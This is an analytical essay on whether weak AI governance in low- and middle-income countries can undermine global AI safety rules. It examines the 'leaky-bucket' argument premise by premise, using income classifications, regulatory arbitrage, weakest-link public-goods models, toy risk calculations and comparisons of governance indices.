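# AI governance gaps in low- and middle-income countries and the leaky-bucket problem

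## The countries, the rules and the origin of the phrase

AI governance means setting and enforcing rules for how people build and use artificial intelligence. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, the policies, standards and guidelines that shape AI come overwhelmingly from wealthy countries. The leaky-bucket argument is that weak governance in some of the other countries can undermine a system of safety rules that works elsewhere, just as a bucket with sound sides still empties through one hole.

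People draw two conclusions from this. The first is that weak governance somewhere can undermine safety everywhere. The second is that those who want to reduce AI risk should therefore direct their advocacy to low- and middle-income countries. Someone could accept the first and still reject the second, because the governance gaps might be real but too small, or too hard to address from outside, to justify the money.

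### Which countries count

Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) are those below the World Bank's high-income threshold. Every July the Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income (GNI) per capita. Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* explains that this figure measures the average income of a country's residents, including what they earn abroad. The thresholds below apply until the end of June 2027 and come from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). The examples come from ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a list that an American accreditor of pharmacy schools keeps for its own use. The list still shows countries that changed groups this year in their old groups, but none of those countries are in the table.

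| Income group | GNI per capita in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Rwanda, Uganda, Mozambique |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | China, Brazil, Indonesia |
| High | more than $14,375 | United States, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |

The groups inform decisions about which countries can borrow on concessional terms, but they are a weak guide to what a government is able to do. A country can move up because its statistics were revised, without its government gaining any inspectors. The July 2026 update covered 218 economies and moved six of them up: Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Viet Nam to upper-middle income, and Togo to lower-middle. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) attributes Togo's rise chiefly to a census that cut the population estimate by 11.7% and so raised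 national income per head. Jordan crossed its threshold after its statistics department recalculated the size of its economy and found it nearly 10% larger than earlier estimates.

Some writers define LMICs more narrowly. Okolo (2024), in *Examining AI in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, includes only low- and lower-middle-income countries, which would exclude China, Brazil and Indonesia. But five of the seven cities she names as growing AI hubs in LMICs (Kuala Lumpur, Johannesburg, São Paulo, Bangkok and Jakarta) are in upper-middle-income countries.

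"Global South" and "Global Majority" are political labels with no income threshold. Okolo avoids "Global South", arguing that it obscures the differences between countries and carries negative geopolitical connotations. Okolo and Raji (2026) later use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation. This group largely overlaps with LMICs, but neither contains the other. Ukraine and Serbia are upper-middle-income countries in Europe, so they are LMICs outside the Global Majority. Chile and Barbados are high-income countries but could still qualify for the label because of their geography and history. Advocates use the terms even more loosely. For example, Podar (2025), a report calling for the Global South to have a voice in AI governance, has a co-signatory from Saudi Arabia, a high-income country.

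China is the most awkward case for the income category. Its GNI per capita in 2025 was $14,230, $145 below the high-income line, according to Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High Income Group*. That income would have exceeded the $14,005 threshold that Okolo cited in 2024. In *High-income status seen around corner*, Zhou and Ouyang (2026) quote Sun Xuegong, the head of a policy department at a Chinese research academy, who expects China to pass the high-income line within one to two years. When it does, the LMIC group will lose nearly all of its most advanced AI companies at once, without any change in how those companies are governed.

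India presents a milder version of the same difficulty. It is a lower-middle-income country, yet it has a large AI sector, a hub in Bangalore, a national AI strategy and research efforts such as AI4Bharat, which builds tools for languages that mainstream models serve badly. A lightly regulated AI hub may well be rich, too, so looking for lax rules only in poor countries would miss Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which court AI companies and have relied more on voluntary guidance than on binding AI laws.

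### Where the frontier developers are

Almost all frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are headquartered in the United States or China. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. An older, broader tally shows a similar concentration. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) cites a Stanford University count of 109 "notable" machine learning models, of which 61 came from the United States, 25 from Western Europe and 15 from China. Egypt, with two, was the only developing country represented. That description excludes China, which the World Bank classifies as middle-income; including it would bring the total from LMICs to 17. Not every notable model is a frontier model, so the tally probably overstates how far frontier work has spread.

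### Company policy, national law, international agreement

Allan Dafoe, whose research agenda helped define the field, described AI governance as the problem of devising global norms, policies and institutions so that advanced AI benefits people. In practice, rules exist at several levels. Some companies write their own. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, lists levels of dangerous capability at which the company would add safeguards to a model. Such a policy binds only the company that wrote it, which can also change it. Developers also cooperate through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Gruver-Barr lists in *Minding the AI Power Gap* among the groups formed alongside government initiatives.

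National law applies to every company under a state's jurisdiction, and Vietnam is one low- or middle-income country that has used it to govern AI. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* describes the country as one of the first in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to put AI governance into binding legislation. It adds that when budgets are tight, ministries can ignore a set of best practices more easily than a statute. Asia Business Law Journal's *Vietnam's multi-layered AI development framework* (2026) places the law in a wider framework, in which policy documents set national priorities, regulation covers the development, provision, deployment and use of AI, and technical standards and voluntary guidelines add detail.

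Through UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, 193 countries adopted the voluntary Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Audrey Azoulay, who led UNESCO at the time, described it as a global framework "giving States the responsibility to apply it at their level".

A safety regime is a set of rules, standards and checks that several states share in order to limit serious harm from AI. The UNESCO text falls short of this because it covers ethics in general and has no binding checks. The Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted in November 2023, does address the risks of the most advanced systems, but it provides no inspectors or penalties. A stronger agreement would probably keep the division of labour that Azoulay described, in which states settle the rules together and each one then implements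 them at home. The leaky-bucket argument applies to the implementation stage.

Whether a state can do so depends on its governance capacity, meaning its ability to write, staff, apply and enforce AI rules. Rwanda approved a National AI Policy in April 2023, with an estimated cost of $76.5 million over five years. According to Pursuit's *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Rwanda had raised $1.2 million as of 2023, and its Responsible AI Office has yet to open. Indonesia's 2020 AI strategy called for an AI Ethics Council, which Pursuit reports still does not exist. Rwanda is a low-income country and Indonesia an upper-middle-income one, so a gap between AI policies and the institutions they need can occur at quite different income levels.

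The argument concerns countries whose governments may sign up to common rules in good faith and then be unable to enforce them. They probably include most low-income countries and many middle-income ones. China is not one of them, because it has the means to enforce its rules, and China's place in any safety regime is a matter for bargaining between great powers. India falls somewhere in between, with more expertise than most countries at its income level. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates could enforce strict rules if they chose to, so a leak there would come from policy, and training officials would not fix it.

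### A comment under a forum post

The argument takes its name from a reader's comment under *The AI governance gaps in developing countries*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The essay began as an entry in a hackathon, a short competition for writing up ideas, whose organisers included the AI safety group Apart Research. The event page, *AI Governance*, lists 47 entries, including this one under the handle ngtr4. A footnote says the author consulted a source on 27 March 2023, so the essay probably dates from that spring. The author revised it after the event and put the total work at 25 to 30 hours.

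The reader who replied had also worried about gaps in global AI governance but was, in the words of the comment, "a bit sceptical of how impactful focusing on developing countries would be". The essay had served as a reminder that LMICs are still part of the ecosystem, the reader went on, and "one hole can cause a leaky bucket". The comment goes no further than that. It gives no account of what would leak, from which country, or how much. Nor does the concession quite answer the doubt. The doubt was about the impact of focusing on developing countries, and the image of the bucket supports only the claim that such countries matter to the whole. (The phrase has no connection with the leaky bucket of the economist Arthur Okun, which stands for the money lost on the way when a government redistributes income from rich to poor.)

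The exchange is odd because the essay itself does not make the leaky-bucket argument. It argues that advanced AI may speed up the exploitation of LMICs, because foreign companies and governments can gather data and sell systems where no effective rules restrain them. The essay's count of 26 LMICs with AI policies or strategies is meant to show how exposed the others are. Throughout, it presents developing countries as at risk, never as a danger to others. It uses the World Bank definition of LMICs, which includes China, yet its leading example of an outside power's involvement is China's infrastructure projects in Africa.

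The reader's remark is about harm to the world, when a governance failure in one country lets through something that hurts people elsewhere. The essay is about harm to the country itself. Later and parallel writing divides the same way. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) asks what countries of the Global South can contribute to governance that lowers the risk of very capable AI pursuing goals at odds with human values and doing serious damage worldwide. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations?*, another forum post, is about harm to the country. It warns that governments and companies in well-governed countries may judge a model fit for release because wealthy societies can absorb the misuse, while regions without the same foundations suffer severe harm.

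Both kinds of harm can result from the lack of a regulator, but their remedies differ. The essay recommends that developing countries require foreign companies to obey local data-privacy law. Such a law, properly enforced, would limit what a company can take from residents, but it would do very little to stop someone in the country from using an AI model to attack a bank abroad.

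## The leaky-bucket argument, premise by premise

To get from an attack on a foreign bank to an advocacy budget for low- and middle-income countries, someone would have to believe five things:

1. Some harms from AI cross borders.
2. The activity behind those harms can arise in, or move to, countries that govern AI weakly.
3. Governance in those countries is weak largely because they lack capacity.
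4. Outside help can raise that capacity.
5. Such help reduces risk at better value than the same effort spent elsewhere.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to conclude that weak governance somewhere can undermine a safety regime. The bank is harmed whether the attacker's government lacked investigators or did not care. The conclusion that advocates should concentrate on LMICs requires all five premises. If a government has chosen to be lax, training its officials will not change its policy. If outside help leaves no lasting capacity, the governance gap will remain, however important it is. And if the same money would remove more risk in Washington, Brussels or Beijing, it should go there, even if the other premises are true.

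Each added premise lowers the confidence one can have in the whole argument. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be 64% sure of the first two together and only about 33% sure of all five.

### How well each premise stands up

Few people dispute that some AI harms cross borders. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes the growth of global initiatives partly to cross-border externalities, meaning effects on people outside the country where an activity takes place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that companies often deploy a system outside the jurisdiction where they developed it, so it can cause harm far from where it was trained. But many harms stay within one country. A biased hiring tool mostly hurts the applicants it screens, so foreign governments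 have little selfish reason to pay for a remedy.

Premise 2 covers two situations. Activity can arise in a weakly governed country when someone there downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, and uses it for fraud. Activity can also move there when a developer shifts its training or data centres to escape rules at home. Moving requires electricity, chips, staff and a strong enough reason to leave, and some of those who predict it have an interest in predicting it. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI warned that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight, and argued that even modest compliance requirements could undermine national security by slowing progress. OpenAI used the premise to argue for fewer rules at home, whereas the leaky-bucket argument uses it to argue for more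 enforcement abroad. A company has a motive to give this warning whether or not anyone would leave, so the warning is weak evidence for either argument.

A company that moves can also remain subject to the rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways to avoid the European Union's AI Act, reports that some observers think parts of the Act are meant to stop developers from escaping it by moving themselves or their systems. Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter, describes a related pressure called the Brussels effect, in which companies that want to sell in Europe often find it cheaper to meet European standards everywhere than to maintain two versions of a product. A developer therefore gains less by moving to a lax country if it keeps its European customers. None of this restrains the person with the downloaded model, because that person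 has no customers to lose.

Pursuit reports that in the AGILE Index 2025, which tracks AI governance in 40 countries, middle-income countries trail high-income ones by over 40 percentage points in implementing it. We would expect such a gap if lack of capacity were the main problem, but it does not show why any particular government is lax. The absence of an AI law also does not prove that governance is weak. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, describes "functional equivalence", in which different institutions reach similar outcomes by different means. For example, a central bank that already punishes lenders for careless automated decisions may protect borrowers well without an AI law.

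There are plenty of proposals for outside help. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) recommends partnerships between richer and poorer countries, and among poorer ones, to share knowledge and pool resources for AI assurance (testing and auditing whether AI systems are fit for use). It leaves for future work the question of where existing tools need significant local adaptation and where countries need entirely new ones. Until someone answers that question, it is hard to say how much of a foreign trainer's knowledge would be useful to a ministry in Kigali.

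Premise 5 is a comparison, so showing that a project in a poor country does good is not enough to establish it. One also needs to estimate what the money would have done elsewhere, and a strong rival use is holding the leading developers and states accountable. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) warns that broad cooperation must not reduce the accountability of these actors, which have disproportionate power to ensure that development is safe. If advocates treat every country as an equally important part of the bucket, the few that host frontier developers will look less responsible than they are.

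### Published versions of the argument

*Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how a leak might work. Nussbaum, a former intelligence analyst for New York State, compares regulating AI to fighting money laundering. He imagines a firm that wants to use a text-generating model to swing an election in a neighbouring country and sell the material to one of the parties. The law at home forbids this, so a holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from a firm in Ireland, buys training data from a country with minimal online privacy protection, runs everything in a data centre it leases in Brazil, and channels the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Each regulator sees one piece of the operation and may find nothing illegal in it.

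Nussbaum concedes that in 2023 the most effective systems were large, expensive and in the hands of firms with a lot to lose, but he expected models to shrink and spread to smaller and less constrained organisations. He also thinks AI will be harder to regulate than ships, which sail under the flags of countries that impose few requirements even though they are huge and easy to track.

This example supports premise 2 well but is hard to reconcile with premise 3. Of the four places Nussbaum names in the scheme, only Brazil is a middle-income country; Bermuda, Ireland and Guernsey are rich. He adds that American states do the same thing. Delaware attracts companies, South Dakota attracts trusts, and Wyoming attracts people who want to avoid tax. He also says that the small countries that register foreign ships profit extensively from giving owners more freedom. All these places chose their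 rules. He proposes making large technology companies do compliance work, as banks do against money laundering, and relying on joint task forces, journalists and whistleblowers, though he says the effort "may not work very well".

*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 United Nations University article by Tshilidzi Marwala, begins with merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. Marwala divides AI governance into international frameworks, national rules and industry standards, and argues that they move at different speeds and often fit together poorly. A change to a safety protocol at a major laboratory can influence development sooner than a treaty that took years to negotiate. Developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might move to a country with fewer restrictions, and avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage.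 The article gives no example of a developer that has moved for this reason.

Marwala's remedies are relevant to regulatory capacity. He wants governments to recognise one another's core safety standards and to align their laws with technical standards, such as those from the International Organization for Standardization, so that a country with few regulators can adopt a working system without designing its own. He would also make market access depend on "governance passports", auditable records of how a developer trained, tested and monitored a model. Ready-made standards would save a small ministry a lot of drafting, but the ministry would still need people who can tell whether a passport is accurate, unless it trusted another country's inspectors to check.

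A more analytical treatment is that of Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, who ask which AI issues warrant rules above the national level. They use four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

- cross-border externalities;
- regulatory arbitrage;
- uneven governance capacity;
- interoperability, or whether national standards work together.

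The paper applies these to nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from international governance in five: oversight of compute providers, content provenance (records of where a piece of media came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. It finds lower or mixed benefits in the other four, which are data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the institutes behind the paper, says in its summary, *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, that uneven capacity creates "systemic vulnerabilities", an idea close to the leaky bucket.

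The framework's first three factors match premises 1 to 3, but nothing in it corresponds to premises 4 and 5. This isn't a flaw, because whether an issue needs international rules is a different question from where a donor should spend the next million dollars. The results still help separate the two kinds of harm in the LessWrong essay and the comment beneath it. The data-privacy laws the essay recommends may be good for residents, but data privacy is one of the areas where Dennis and colleagues see less to gain from international action.

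International rules also have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists constraints on sovereignty, less room for regulatory experiments, and long negotiations between countries with different priorities. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments and companies to face a trade-off between arbitrage if rules differ too much and fragmentation if each country closes itself off. This may push countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules in clubs. A club of rich countries would be easier to form than a global regime, but it would still leave out the weakly governed countries.

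### Arbitrage, havens, races and leakage

People who worry about weak jurisdictions use several terms for the problem, which differ in who acts and what they do. In regulatory arbitrage, a company moves or restructures an activity so that laxer rules apply. Restructuring doesn't require the company to relocate. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that if liability begins above a certain amount of training compute, developers have a reason to rearrange their work around the cutoff. Arbitrage also occurs between rich countries. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) expects some developers to choose the national sandbox that looks least strict.

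A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction that attracts business by offering lax rules or lax enforcement. A country that lacks inspectors becomes a haven only when somebody goes there for that reason. In a race to the bottom, governments weaken or postpone rules for fear of losing business to one another. This can happen even if no company relocates. If the problem is a race, the governments that most need to reach an agreement are those with an AI industry to lose, and few of them are in low-income countries.

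In climate policy, carbon leakage is the rise in one country's emissions caused by restrictions in another, for instance when a steelmaker moves its furnaces abroad after a carbon tax. Economists can express it as a share of the original cut, so leakage of 30% means that emissions rise by 30 tonnes abroad for every 100 cut at home. The nearest AI parallel is also in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, which warns that taxes on data centres would encourage companies to relocate computation to lower-tax jurisdictions. The paper proposes that governments adopt such taxes together, or tax the consumption of AI services, which is harder to move. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes the same pattern in risk regulation generally, where a rule appears to succeed while the harm returns elsewhere in a different form.

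The bucket image covers both harm that strict rules elsewhere have displaced into a country with weak rules and harm that would have occurred there anyway. Only the displaced harm reduces what the strict rules achieve, so fraud with a downloaded model is not leakage in this sense if it would have happened regardless.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

How much one weak country matters depends on how countries' efforts combine. Economists treat safety from a shared danger as a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had usually assumed the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions, and added two other possibilities. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three with the defence of a city.

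| Rule | Level of protection | The city | An AI case that comes close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | total of all efforts | One wall, as strong as the combined work of its builders | Fraud and other harms that grow with the amount of misuse |
| Weakest link | lowest single effort | One wall of uneven height, which attackers cross at the lowest point | An attack from any one country that does worldwide damage |
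| Best shot | highest single effort | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | A safety technique that one laboratory discovers and publishes |

Varian works out what self-interested parties would do under each rule. Party *i* puts in effort *xᵢ* at a cost of *cᵢ* per unit and gains *vᵢ* if the system holds. The party's expected payoff is *P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ*, where *F* is the sum, minimum or maximum of everyone's efforts and *P(F)* is the probability that the system holds. Under the sum rule, the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio puts in all the effort and the others free ride. Under the weakest-link rule, effort above the lowest level is wasted, so everyone matches the effort of the party with the lowest benefit-cost ratio.

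For AI, this suggests that safety would depend on a country that finds enforcement expensive or expects to gain little from it. Outside help that lowers that country's enforcement costs would raise everyone's protection, but only up to the point where another country became the weakest.

Hirshleifer also found that free riding does less damage under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, the lowest effort determines the result, so a country that slacks off lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had volunteers contribute one after another and observed the predicted pattern. This is mildly encouraging for premise 3, since governments that value safety would have little reason to shirk, and cost would be the main obstacle.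 But Varian found that when costs differ between parties, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties join, because a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs. That likelihood is close to its maximum in a regime with 190 members, which includes almost every state.

The risks from training frontier models mostly do not follow the weakest-link rule, at least as far as poor countries are concerned. The economist Scott Barrett describes weakest links as global public goods that depend on the states that contribute the least. A review of his book, *Why Cooperate?*, contrasts them with the fight against climate change, which can succeed without Monaco and Montenegro because those countries emit so little. Similarly, efforts to govern frontier training can succeed without a country that has no large data centre and no frontier developer. According to *How Could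 AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), what matters is whether international measures cover the actors and activities relevant to the hazard. Few are relevant to frontier training. Blomquist and colleagues discuss whether a few great powers might form a "privileged group", meaning states with enough resources and enough to gain that they would provide a public good whatever others did. They caution that rivalry between those powers could cancel some of the benefit.

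Misuse of models that anyone can download comes closer to a weakest-link problem. Someone with a biological design tool, for example, could work from any country with suitable hardware. But developers decide whether to release their models, and almost all frontier developers are in the United States or China. The least careful of them determines what becomes available to everybody, so part of the weakest link may be a company in a country with plenty of governance capacity.

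Most AI risks probably fall between the pure types. Cornes (2007) analyses such intermediate cases, including "weaker-link" goods, for which low contributions affect the result more than high ones, but the lowest contribution does not determine it alone.

### Three invented countries

A small calculation shows what happens under the sum rule. Countries A, B and C host 70%, 29% and 1% of some risky AI activity. Their governance strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Each country's contribution to global risk is its share of the activity multiplied by (1 − strength), so the total is

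0.70 × 0.1 + 0.29 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.107.

An advocate can either help C raise its strength from 0.2 to 0.5 or persuade A to go from 0.9 to 0.95. The table compares these options, first with the original shares of activity and then after some activity has moved to C.

| | Original shares | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in A, B and C | 70%, 29%, 1% | 63%, 26%, 11% |
| Total risk | 0.107 | 0.177 |
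| Reduction from strengthening C | 0.003 | 0.033 |
| Reduction from strengthening A | 0.035 | about 0.032 |

With the original shares, the modest improvement in A removes almost twelve times as much risk as the large one in C. Helping C would be more cost-effective only if it cost less than about a twelfth as much. After the move, the two improvements remove nearly the same amount of risk. If activity leaves A and B in proportion to their size, the improvement in C removes more risk than the one in A once C's share passes roughly 10.5%. C was the worst-governed country both before and after the move, so the advocate could not decide where to work from the weakness of its governance alone.

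The calculation so far takes the move as given. Suppose instead that stricter rules in A cause it. With A at 0.95 and the shares at 63%, 26% and 11%, total risk is about 0.146, up from 0.107 before A's reform. In this example, the reform increases total risk once C's share exceeds about 6%. The leaky-bucket argument is most persuasive in this case, because strengthening governance where it is already strong makes the overall outcome worse. Acting early in C also becomes more valuable. If C had already reached 0.5 and this had been enough to keep the activity from moving, total risk after A's reform would be 0.069 instead of 0.146.

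The result depends on how much activity relocates, and the numbers are invented. The calculation also assumes that an activity is equally dangerous wherever it takes place, which overstates C's importance if the most dangerous work stays in A. Costs could favor either country. Hiring the first few inspectors in a small ministry may be cheap, while gaining the last few points of strength in a rich country may require a long fight with a powerful industry.

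### One failure among 190 countries

Now suppose that a single failure anywhere is a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose also that each of 190 countries has a 99% chance of avoiding a failure over some period, independently of the others. The chance that all 190 succeed is 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 85%. If advocates made 95 of the countries perfectly reliable, the chance of at least one failure would still be about 62%.

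That is a small benefit for an enormous effort, and most of the benefit comes late. Perfecting governance in the first 95 countries lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 24 percentage points, and perfecting it in the other 95 removes the remaining 62. To get below 10%, advocates would have to perfect it in 180 of the 190. The weakest-link picture implies that fixing a few countries achieves very little, even though it makes every country sound important.

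The result is less bleak if failures are serious but survivable. The damage then depends on how many failures occur, and perfecting governance in half the countries cuts the expected number from 1.9 to 0.95, so expected damage falls in proportion to the effort.

Countries may also differ greatly in reliability. Suppose 180 countries are 99.9% reliable and ten are only 90% reliable. The chance of at least one failure is then about 71%, and raising those ten to the standard of the rest reduces it to about 17%. This is the strongest numerical case for a targeted programme, but it depends on knowing which ten countries are less reliable, and they might include one or two rich havens.

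A measure that raised all 190 countries from 99% to 99.9% at once would produce the same 17%. A developer's decision not to publish the weights of a dangerous model might work like that, since it would protect against misuse in every country without requiring any of their governments to hire inspectors. So even a weakest-link risk can be a reason to concentrate on the developer.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because people who intend harm can choose where to work. If they can operate equally well from any of the 95 countries whose governance remains imperfect, fixing the other 95 may only make them move. But a country's governance can deter them without being perfect. In a simple model of one attacker and one defender, Varian finds that the attacker gives up if the defender's costs, relative to what it has at stake, are lower than the attacker's. Fixing governance in some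 countries is therefore worth more when it is hard to move to the others. Moving is hard for a group that needs thousands of chips and a reliable power supply, but much easier for someone with a downloaded model and a laptop.

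## What governance capacity is and how it is measured

The calculations above gave each country a governance strength between 0 and 1, which nobody measures directly. Several organisations publish similar country scores, but most of these reflect how well a country can use AI or how much its government has written about AI. Judging whether a country could enforce a safety rule requires narrower evidence.

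### Six parts of capacity

For example, to enforce a rule that companies must test a model for dangerous capabilities before offering it to the public, a government needs the legal authority to demand the results and a regulator responsible for requesting them. The regulator needs staff who can tell a good test from a bad one, and the means to repeat it. If the company refuses to comply, a court must be able to impose a penalty large enough to deter refusal. If the company is based abroad, as most frontier developers are for most countries, the regulator also needs help from the authorities there.

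| Part | Evidence to look for | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A statute that lets officials demand documents, inspect a system or halt its use | A strategy or a set of ethical principles |
| Regulator | A named body with a head in post and money to spend | A body that exists only in the statute |
| Technical staff | Filled posts for people who can evaluate a model | A one-week course |
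| Access and test facilities | A right to examine models, and a computing budget | The developer's own test report |
| Courts and penalties | Fines that companies have paid, convictions that survived appeal | A large maximum fine that nobody has imposed |
| Cross-border cooperation | Foreign authorities that hand over evidence on request | Membership of a network |

These parts depend on one another. A country that scores 0.9 on five of them and 0 on the regulator averages 0.75, yet nobody there will enforce the rule. Multiplying the scores gives 0, which is more accurate. Multiplication sometimes understates capacity, because a regulator without a laboratory can use a foreign laboratory's results. But with an average, good internet connections can offset a missing regulator, and at least one well-known index, discussed later, works roughly this way.

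### Will, readiness and strategy documents

Capacity differs from political will, which is whether a government wants to enforce a rule. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, notes that many countries lack skills, institutions, infrastructure and financing "even where there is political will". If a donor offered to pay for a regulator's staff and equipment for ten years, a government that lacked only capacity would start enforcing the rule, while one that lacked will would take the money and still leave companies alone.

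Real cases are harder to classify because budgets reflect choices as well as available money. A finance ministry that gives a regulator too little to hire investigators may be short of money, or it may prefer a less active regulator.

Partnership on AI lists political will separately from gaps in capacity. It says political will may be weak because the poorest countries have more urgent problems, such as hunger and ethnic violence, and because many people believe that testing AI systems slows their adoption. It also describes a fear of diplomatic retaliation. The EU's AI Act has provoked threats of tariffs, and a country that depends on foreign aid would find such threats harder to withstand. Its government might decide not to use its inspectors even if it had them and wanted to use them.

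Governance capacity also differs from readiness to use AI, which depends on electricity, connectivity, engineers and companies that want the technology. Some of these help a regulator too, but a country can have millions of chatbot users even if no one there has the power to inspect the software.

Strategy documents are the weakest evidence of capacity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that national AI strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile the Government AI Readiness Index for the consultancy Oxford Insights, report that 29 countries in sub-Saharan Africa have a strategy in place or in preparation. Thirteen countries in the region commit to monitoring AI risks, but only four set out in detail how to assess them.

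### What the indices count

Richer countries score higher on average on the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (Vota, 2026) gives average scores of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. These scores should not be read as levels of governance capacity, because the index measures more than governance. According to *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (Melina, 2024), it tracks 174 economies in four areas: digital infrastructure; human capital and labour market policies; innovation and economic integration; and regulation.

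Only the last of these concerns enforcement. The IMF's *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (2024) describes it as covering how well a country's legal framework adapts to digital business models and whether governance is strong enough for effective enforcement. This is relevant, but it concerns the general quality of the state, so a country could do well on it without ever having applied a rule to an AI system.

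The Oxford Insights index covers 195 countries and combines 69 indicators into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. It measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", which is much broader than whether it can restrain those who build or use AI. The governance pillar covers a government's principles for AI, how the government itself applies them, and whether the regulatory environment can adapt. Voluntary programmes can count as well as laws, because Iida and colleagues want to allow for different ways of reaching the same goal.

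A high ranking can therefore hide a weakness that matters for safety. Bolivia scores zero for policy capacity but ranks 139th, two places above Angola, which scores higher for both policy capacity (15.5) and governance (53.0 against 43.5). Bolivia makes up the difference elsewhere, mainly in its government's use of digital services and AI. Someone worried about enforcement would probably rank Angola higher. Egypt scores a perfect 100 for policy capacity and France scores 77.5, but few people would conclude that Egypt is better able to make an AI company follow its rules.

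The index also depends on what outsiders can see. China scores 49 for public sector adoption, below Albania's 69. Iida and colleagues think the index understates China's position because its government discloses little and its technology sector works largely apart from Western platforms. China rose from 23rd to 8th between the 2024 and 2025 editions, but Oxford Insights changed the guiding question and the method in the same year, so the rise does not measure progress alone. Oxford Insights also replaced the first version of the 2025 edition, published that December, because it contained incorrect scores.

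The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closest to measuring enforcement. Its second edition covers 135 countries. A local expert in each country collected evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, this edition distinguishes more sharply between having a framework and carrying it out. Where countries had an active framework on a topic, the experts found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the Global South. In the Global South, 78% of the frameworks were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

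Implementation here includes programmes, budgets and consultations as well as oversight bodies and monitoring. This may explain why African governments had implemented 66% of frameworks on labour and skills but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. A ministry can implement a skills framework by running courses, while an ethics framework may require it to tell a company or another ministry to stop what it is doing. Only 21% of the 170 African cases, or about 36, were legally enforceable.

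The index also concentrates on human rights, including workers' rights, children's rights and how governments themselves use algorithms, so it mostly covers harms to a country's own residents. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a country could stop someone from using AI to attack a bank abroad.

The two indices disagree sharply about some countries:

| Country | Rank in Oxford Insights index (of 195) | Score in Global Index on Responsible AI (of 100) |
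|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 53.3 |
| China | 8 | 43.6 |
| Brazil | 22 | 63.3 |
| New Zealand | 38 | 45.8 |
| Kenya | 68 | 39.5 |
| Nigeria | 70 | 45.9 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 119 | 51.6 |

The indices' different purposes explain most of this. The United States has unmatched companies and research, which count heavily toward readiness but little toward protection. Kyrgyzstan's results are harder to explain. Oxford Insights gives it a low governance score and a low overall rank, whereas the Global Index places it second in Asia, ahead of South Korea and Singapore. The two teams may have counted different documents or stopped collecting data at different times. Either way, one of these numbers alone is not a sound basis for a funding decision.

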